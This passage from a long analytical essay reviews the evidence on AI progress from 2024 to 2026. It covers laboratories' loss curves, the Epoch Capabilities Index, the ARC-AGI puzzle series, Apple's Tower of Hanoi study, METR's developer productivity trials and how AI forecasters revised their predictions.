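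The release dates also make the acceleration look sharper than it was. A laboratory can build several products on one pretrained base, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost exactly the same loss. Much of the flat stretch therefore reflects OpenAI reusing old bases rather than trying and failing to improve them. GPT-4.5 had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. If OpenAI had kept building on GPT-4.5's base, the loss would have dropped earlier and the bend in 2026 would be gentler.

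An unwilling company could also manipulate its perplexity figures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to something that does occur. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but subtler tricks might get past them. OpenAI had no obvious reason to do this, since it published the record voluntarily.

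Anthropic has also published figures, which partly addresses the objection that the record covers only OpenAI. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That curve also falls over time. Each laboratory tests on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors. Two laboratories with different data have both reported recent gains in pretraining, so OpenAI's gains are less likely to be an accident of its test.

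### A measure of what models can do

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most of the argument in 2025 was about how useful models were. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Among the models that had the highest score when they came out, Epoch fitted one trend line to the 10 that did not reason at length and another to the 13 that did. Scores rose 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 points a year for the reasoning models, from September 2024 to June 2026.

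The index helps explain why GPT-4.5 was such a letdown. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about two points above the line for models of its kind and nearly nine above the first GPT-4o. But o1, a reasoning model released by OpenAI two months earlier, had scored 142.7. Customers were comparing a very expensive product with a cheaper one that did better on most tests.

GPT-5 was almost exactly as good as the trend implied, though many reviewers treated it as evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 150.1 on the day GPT-5 was released, and the model scored 150.0. GPT-5 was itself used to fit the line, but it was only one of 13 models. The improvement felt smaller because OpenAI had released o1 and o3 after GPT-4, so GPT-5 was 24 points better than GPT-4 but only about three points better than the company's previous best.

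Progress stayed on that line. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, when the line stood at 162.0. If models had kept improving at the old rate of 6 points a year, the best would have been in the low 140s. This record shows neither the skeptics' ceiling nor the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's loss.

#### Why the two measures disagree

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by Kaplan that shows the gap between the measures most clearly. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149, although their losses are all between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because reinforcement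 learning can add a great deal.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, better pretraining and everything else each account for roughly half of progress.

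It is still unclear why a sharp bend in the loss since February 2026 produced no matching bend in the index. On December 5, METR's researchers suggested that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use a long answer, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts a single next token, while the benchmarks mostly reward what it can work out over thousands of tokens. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual research.

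Epoch AI's index also can't separate the effects of three changes that developers made within a few months: they scaled up reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI found the same speed-up in three of four other measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools to solve unusual machine-learning problems, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

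A high score on benchmarks may also overstate what a model does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on the index with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the longest tasks that their models complete 80 per cent of the time. The forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. This counts against converting index points into months of human labor. It doesn't show that models had hit a ceiling, because in the same data OpenAI's models handled longer tasks over time, though they improved more slowly than the forecasts implied.

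### Which explanations survived

The view that pretraining had hit a ceiling held up worst. It implied that loss would flatten and capability gains would slow, but by late 2026 loss was falling faster than ever and capability had stayed on its earlier trend. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI got remarkably little from pretraining between early 2023 and late 2025.

The idea of a permanent data shortage is also hard to defend, because the internet did not get much bigger in 2026. The companies may have found other material, such as text written by their own models, but neither has published what it trained on. If they did find other material, running out of web pages was an obstacle they could get around. Sutskever had mentioned machine-written text in his talk as one thing people might try, so he had allowed for this possibility.

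The chip shortage explanation fits the timing, because OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in the year it was due to receive the larger systems. But the scaling law makes it unlikely that bigger runs account for the whole drop. If the floor were zero, a drop from 0.90 to 0.78 would take more than 17 times the computing power. With a floor of 0.3 it would take more than 80 times as much, and with the 0.25 of reducible loss in the earlier example, several hundred thousand times. Later research found somewhat better returns than Kaplan's exponent implies, which would lower all these figures, but an increase of several hundred thousand times in nine months is not feasible. OpenAI probably changed its methods or data as well. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would show how much of the drop came from bigger runs and how much from other changes.

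According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. That is less than outsiders had assumed, and not many times more than the usual outside estimates for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. The improvement in these models seems to have come more from better methods than from more computing power.

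Reinforcement learning explains the slowdown best. It accounts for flat loss and rising scores in the same years more neatly than any rival explanation, and it also accounts for GPT-4.5, a technical success that few people wanted to buy. The timing at different companies supports it too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger observes that the speed-up in the index during 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same change in training, a year later. If so, each company got one jump from it, and a second jump would need a different cause. The explanation also implied that the laboratories would return to pretraining when the easy gains ran out. They did, but it did not predict that the loss would then fall seven times as fast.

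### What either camp had agreed to accept

A fair test was available from the start, which was to check whether ten times the computing power still cut the reducible loss by about 11 per cent. Only the laboratories could run it, and in 2024 they did not publish the results. Altman, who had access to them, said "there is no wall" but gave no number that could have refuted him. Sutskever gave no date by which pretraining would end. Raschka's denial was better because it concerned something a laboratory could measure, and later did, but he had not said how small a gain would make him withdraw it. Outsiders who declared a wall could not have named a loss figure, but they could have predicted a score on a public benchmark for the end of 2026, and few did.

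The optimists changed their plans more than their language. While Altman was denying that there was a wall, OpenAI gave its giant model a more modest name, moved its effort to reasoning, and for two and a half years released almost no models with a better pretrained base. In effect, it had lowered its expectations for pretraining but not for AI. Sutskever was the most prominent person to change his mind in public. A year after his Vancouver talk, he was still saying that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. People who called the slowdown a wall have had only two weeks to respond to OpenAI's figures.

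The view that money was earning more in reinforcement learning predicted the most about what followed. "There is no wall" turned out to be true, but it would have fitted almost any future in which AI kept improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI itself may help to bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. Others can check this forecast against his own chart, because such a burst should make the loss fall even faster than 0.156 a year. He presented it only as a possibility, so an ordinary year would not prove him wrong.

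## Failed tests: abstract puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and a trial of software developers

Three other tests from the same period were public, unlike the laboratories' loss figures, and at first all seemed to favor the skeptics. Language models failed at puzzles that many people find easy. Reasoning models lost track of the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a children's game with disks and pegs. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The quality of the evidence varied widely, and some of the results have held up much better than others.

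### Puzzles that practice should not help with

François Chollet, the Google researcher whom Marcus had quoted on diminishing returns, thought that most AI tests rewarded practice. A program that has seen enough examples of a game will play it well, but its score is a poor guide to how it would do at a different game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen before.

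To measure this, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this small invented example, letters are colored squares and dots are empty ones:

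```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . .      . . .     . B .      . . .     Y . R
. . .  ->  . . .     . . Y  ->  . B .     . . .  ->  ?
. G .      R G .     . B .      . B Y     Y B .
```

In both examples, each square falls down its column until it reaches the bottom or lands on another square. The answer therefore has two yellow squares stacked on the left, with a blue and a red square beside them in the bottom row.

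Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some secret so that no system could have read their answers. Solving them requires no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering one answer is little help with the next.

Human scores depend on who takes the test. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every one. In an independent study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on a public set, although for 99 per cent of the puzzles, at least one of the ten people assigned to it found the solution. When the organizers of later versions say that humans score 100 per cent, they mean that people can solve every puzzle, though a typical person would not solve them all.

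### What Chollet expected a solution to mean

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do would let people program a machine by showing it a handful of examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence. By 2024 he thought the industry's focus on language models was delaying such a program. He said OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

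The scores at the time supported Chollet. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, he noted that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. Language models had improved enormously at almost everything else in those four years, so the stall was good evidence that larger pretraining runs alone did not produce this skill. That evidence still holds, because in March 2026 models that answered without first reasoning at length continued to do badly on the original puzzles.

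On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Some people objected to this, but the organizers publish those puzzles for training and had tested o3 on different ones.

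In January 2025 Chollet wrote on Bluesky that the first ARC test had been the most basic assessment possible. He said that a system that failed it could hardly adapt to anything unfamiliar, and that passing showed only that a system's ability to adapt was greater than zero. He had promised much more of the test in 2019, and the puzzles had not changed since. His own definition of intelligence as efficiency gave him a better reason for caution, because o3 had needed a huge amount of computing to gain its last 12 points.

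### The second test

By then Chollet had co-founded the ARC Prize, a foundation that runs contests on the puzzles. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, with the same format but harder rules. No system scored above 5 per cent at first, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The winner of that year's contest reached 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle, and the grand prize, which required 85 per cent, was not awarded. Commercial models scored higher because contest entries had to run on limited hardware. In December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 per cent, about the same as a system by the startup Poetiq that refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Later that month Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

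Chollet's side was less impressed than it had been by o3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that the models could reason well only where their training had given them enough knowledge. It also warned of a new kind of contamination, in which a model has been trained on so many similar puzzles that a secret one is no longer really new to it. In a Fast Company interview quoted on the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet dismissed the laboratories' gains as a form of brute force applied in advance.

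People could test that explanation. If the models had merely practiced on one kind of puzzle, the gap should reopen on an unfamiliar kind, and in March 2026 it did.

Teams beat ARC-AGI-2 itself during the year. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in the contest that ended in December, and the winner scored 91.25. Entrants could not use the internet or the best commercial models. One of them, Simon Frieder, shrank an openly available Chinese model to fit on four modest graphics chips. His agents wrote programs to transform the grids, tested them on the examples and passed them to another agent for correction. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 87.22 on the public leaderboard and credits many complementary choices instead of any single trick. Memorized answers can't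 explain such scores, though a year and a half of practice on the format surely helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with hundreds of simple turn-based games. Players are not told the rules or the goal, and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on whether players win and how many actions they need. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that humans scored 100 per cent and frontier AI scored 0.26 per cent. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

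In February 2026 Chollet had written that he expected AI to saturate this test in about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted it. According to The Decoder, he also argued that anyone who believes AGI is possible should expect a true AGI to solve the games eventually, because ordinary people can. By this argument, a system that cannot solve the games is not an AGI, but solving them does not prove that a system is one.

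OpenAI blamed part of its low scores on the harness that connected its models to the games. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model loses its reasoning between requests, except for the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test with two settings enabled, one that preserved this reasoning and one that condensed long histories. On one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the complaint was reasonable, because people playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

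On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, it reached 99.9 per cent and never fell below 96.7, even with reasoning switched off. The standard harness therefore measured, in large part, how well a model performs after losing its memory.

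| Test | Launched | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 91.25%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

Each side emphasized the result that suited it. Latent.Space's enthusiastic review, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), opened with the 99.9 per cent score alone. Constantin's critical report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), attributed the better score to the harness software. Comparing the models in the same harness shows that both the model and the harness matter. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the company estimated that Sol would score about 30, according to a Hacker News comment by intenex. Astra's lead was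 therefore about 55 points with the standard harness and an estimated 70 with OpenAI's features, so Constantin's headline is misleading. The launch review is also misleading because it gives the top score without its conditions.

The result also refuted ARC Prize's expectation that even when AI solved a game, it would need far more actions than a person. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median among people who finished the level, a stricter standard than the median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize published this failed expectation next to the scores, which few organizations in this history have done.

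ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Others were less careful. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the release, without defining it. Marcus objected to Huang's claim, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he also claimed the model's symbolic notes on the games as vindication.

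Chollet wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A month later, TechRadar ran his 2024 remark about OpenAI in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). The headline did not mention that he had since revised his forecast.

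By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with OpenAI's features. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but the foundation has always described the series as a measure of whatever gap remains between people and machines, and a new test fits that purpose. The first gap took five years to close and the third took less than six months, which is a reason not to expect the fourth to last long.

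### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

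The number of moves grows very fast. To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then:

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. The method is always the same, so anyone who understands it could in principle solve the puzzle with any number of disks.

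The Apple team asked the models to write out every move. The models solved small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and failed completely with a few more. They also wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Skeptics took this as proof that such models do not really reason. Critics of the paper raised three objections.

The first objection concerned output limits. If each move takes ten tokens, fifteen disks need about 330,000 tokens, more than these models could write in one answer. This is a good objection to the largest puzzles, and the researchers later removed those with more than twelve disks. But it can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a full solution needs only about 2,500 tokens. The researchers also found that the first wrong move at that size usually came around the fortieth, long before a model could have run out of room.

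A related argument is that small error rates compound over long puzzles. A model that gets each move right 199 times out of 200 will solve five disks 86 per cent of the time, seven disks 53 per cent, eight disks 28 per cent and ten disks less than 1 per cent. Its performance seems to collapse suddenly, although its accuracy per move is the same at every size. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. If a model's first mistake comes at about the fortieth move because it makes one error in 40 moves, it should solve only 46 per cent of the five-disk puzzles, yet the models did not begin to collapse until seven disks. Their error rate per move evidently rose as the puzzles grew.

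The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, this is impossible. The researchers had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them, an error that undermined their River Crossing results.

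The third objection was that writing out thousands of moves tests a model's ability to produce long output more than its reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several of the same models, when asked for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens. It also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is obvious once the player knows the method, while the shortest solution to a block-stacking puzzle can be hard to find even when it has few moves.

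The point about difficulty is right, but the test with programs is weaker evidence than it seems. The comment gives no detailed scores and calls the test preliminary. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could write the program from memory. The test shows that the models could express the method as a program, but it doesn't explain why they could not follow it for more than a few dozen moves.

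A month later, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported new tests of the two most disputed puzzles. The models solved River Crossing cases with more than 100 pairs when given only puzzles that have solutions, so Apple was wrong about that puzzle. Apple was at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi, where the models still stumbled at around eight disks even when the researchers let them work through it in stages.

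Many people on both sides cited only the findings that suited them. Skeptics who called the paper conclusive rarely mentioned the impossible puzzles, and optimists who called it debunked rarely mentioned that the failures at eight disks had persisted in a second test. Neither group had much reason to extend the result to later models. The closest later evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra wrote its own software for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For one maze, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These games do not show whether Astra could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, but they do show that it could invent methods for puzzles that no textbook contains.

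### Sixteen programmers

The third test, run by METR, the nonprofit that later analyzed OpenAI's loss figures, measured whether AI made good programmers faster at their ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. Otherwise, the developers would have saved AI for the tasks it suits, making the comparison unfair.

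The trial ran from February to June 2025. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect could have been very small. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged the effect, because even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent gain they perceived. The researchers also examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards. The developers knew their code very well, so the AI could help them less than it would have helped a newcomer.

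Skeptics cited the trial widely, often as proof that AI slows programmers down in general. It covered 16 developers working in code they knew well with the tools of early 2025. One participant later wrote about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The same developer thought newer models had already changed the situation, and that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

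#### Why METR could not repeat it

METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, recruiting 10 of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones, and paying them $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Tasks took the new recruits 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a gain.

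The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks on which they most wanted its help. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25 per cent of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those five, the measured saving is only 14 per cent. METR concluded that the true gain could be much higher than its figures, that developers were probably faster with AI than a year before, and that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. It then began to redesign the study.

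Optimists misread the follow-up much as skeptics had misread the original. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost. He was right, because METR had called the data unreliable and the posts left out the smaller figure for the new recruits. But the follow-up should have weakened confidence in the earlier finding of a slowdown, because METR itself thought the situation had changed. The update also got less attention than the original. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that the first result was "all over the place", but its writer came across the February update only some time later.

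METR has since tried other methods. In May 2026 it surveyed people about how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced (METR, 2026). The two can differ because someone may use AI for a job they would never have started without it. METR described such surveys as flawed but useful. Their main flaw is that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as METR's own trial showed. More recently, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This estimate covers a whole company using the tools of late 2026, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but it does make the trial a poor guide to the present.

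### The three questions for the failed tests

Chollet set clearer tests than almost any other skeptic. He published the puzzles, his foundation offered a prize for a score of 85 per cent, and he predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year. But he never named a score that would convince him a system was an AGI, so he could welcome each solution and publish something harder. The Apple researchers did not say what a later model would have to do to change their conclusion. METR recorded the developers' forecasts before the work began and repeated its experiment, which could have refuted its first result. OpenAI did not say in advance what score would count against its approach, but its complaint about the harness was specific enough for others to check.

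Chollet also changed his forecast, and METR changed both its view and its method. The 16 developers lowered their estimate of the time AI saved them only from 24 to 20 per cent, but they hadn't seen the measurements when they gave the second figure, so they were misjudging their own experience rather than rejecting the evidence. OpenAI responded by changing the settings, and ARC Prize now publishes scores both ways.

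Several of the explanations predicted later results. Chollet's claim that models had passed ARC-AGI-2 through practice implied that they would fail an unfamiliar test, and they did fail ARC-AGI-3 for about five months. OpenAI's claim that the harness was hiding its models' ability implied that scores would jump when the models kept their reasoning, and they did. The critics of Apple's paper were right that models would solve River Crossing when given solvable versions, but those who blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on output limits alone were wrong. The follow-up to METR's study gives some support to optimists who had responded that the tools had already improved, but developers' reluctance to work without AI has made that claim hard to test.

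## What forecasters did when they were wrong

METR could show that the programmers in its trial had misjudged their own speed only because it had asked them for a numerical estimate beforehand. Some people make numerical forecasts about AI as a whole, such as a test score, a probability or a year. Anyone can later check how far off such a forecast was and whether the forecaster revised it.

### Competition mathematics

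In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The hardest was MATH, a set of contest problems his group had released. The best system at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

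AI scored 50.3 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecasters had expected. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters had thought a score this high very unlikely by then. They had also predicted 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where the actual score was about 68. They slightly overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tests whether a system still recognizes pictures that have been altered to fool it.

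Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which might have made them look worse than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who had no such limit. They gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3 per cent even by 2026.

The size of the miss was partly luck. Google published its 50.3 per cent on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7 per cent and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters' mistake was leaving almost no room for a jump. One of Steinhardt's readers pointed out a precedent. The best score on Lambada, a language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's release.

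Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that the MATH result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably close on MATH, but the MMLU result again landed far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU forecast was lower than the score expected from combining two published methods. Two questions are too few to prove that he had learned to forecast AI, but he had changed his forecasts after a bad miss, and the new ones were more accurate.

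### A tournament meant to change minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. The organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

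After four months of this, few forecasters had changed their minds about the long run. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 9 per cent, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

Participants revised their short-term forecasts when a result came in. In the opening stage, the superforecasters were 95 per cent sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 per cent. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Google's result or run out of time to use it. Their final forecasts were much higher, and one participant cited Steinhardt's scoring of the 2021 forecasts as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". No result in 2022 could settle a question about 2100, so participants had only each other's arguments to consider on those questions.

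By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
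| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were closer by a factor of about 2.5, though they too underestimated AI on every question. The table's likelihood ratios for the four questions multiply to about 65. If the four results were independent, an observer who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favor the experts on AI by 65 to 1. But they are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to one surprise counted four times, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

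The experts' advantage disappeared outside AI, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. In both energy and AI, the experts expected more from the technology than the generalist superforecasters did. Their optimism made their AI forecasts more accurate because progress there was unusually fast, so their better scores do not show that they understood why it was fast.

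Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The people who scored best on the short-term questions were about as worried about 2100 as the others.

### Asking the same question again

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The date moved one year earlier between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

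The wording of the question affected forecasts more than news about AI did. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task and, separately, when they would be able to do every occupation. The answers should be similar, since occupations consist of tasks, but in 2023 they were 2047 and 2116. Both dates were earlier than in 2022, so the direction of the change is believable, but neither year deserves much trust. Each survey also reached a different mix of people, so a change in the average does not show that anyone changed their mind.

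The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and agriculture is at level 9. The panel answered the same question again between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

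The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' rise was about twice as large and closed about half of the gap between the two groups. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 per cent raised it and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point. The public's average rose by 0.07.

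It is too early to score forecasts about 2040, but the same survey included a question that could be checked sooner. METR had found that the best model could complete tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel had expected over more than eight months had happened in three weeks.

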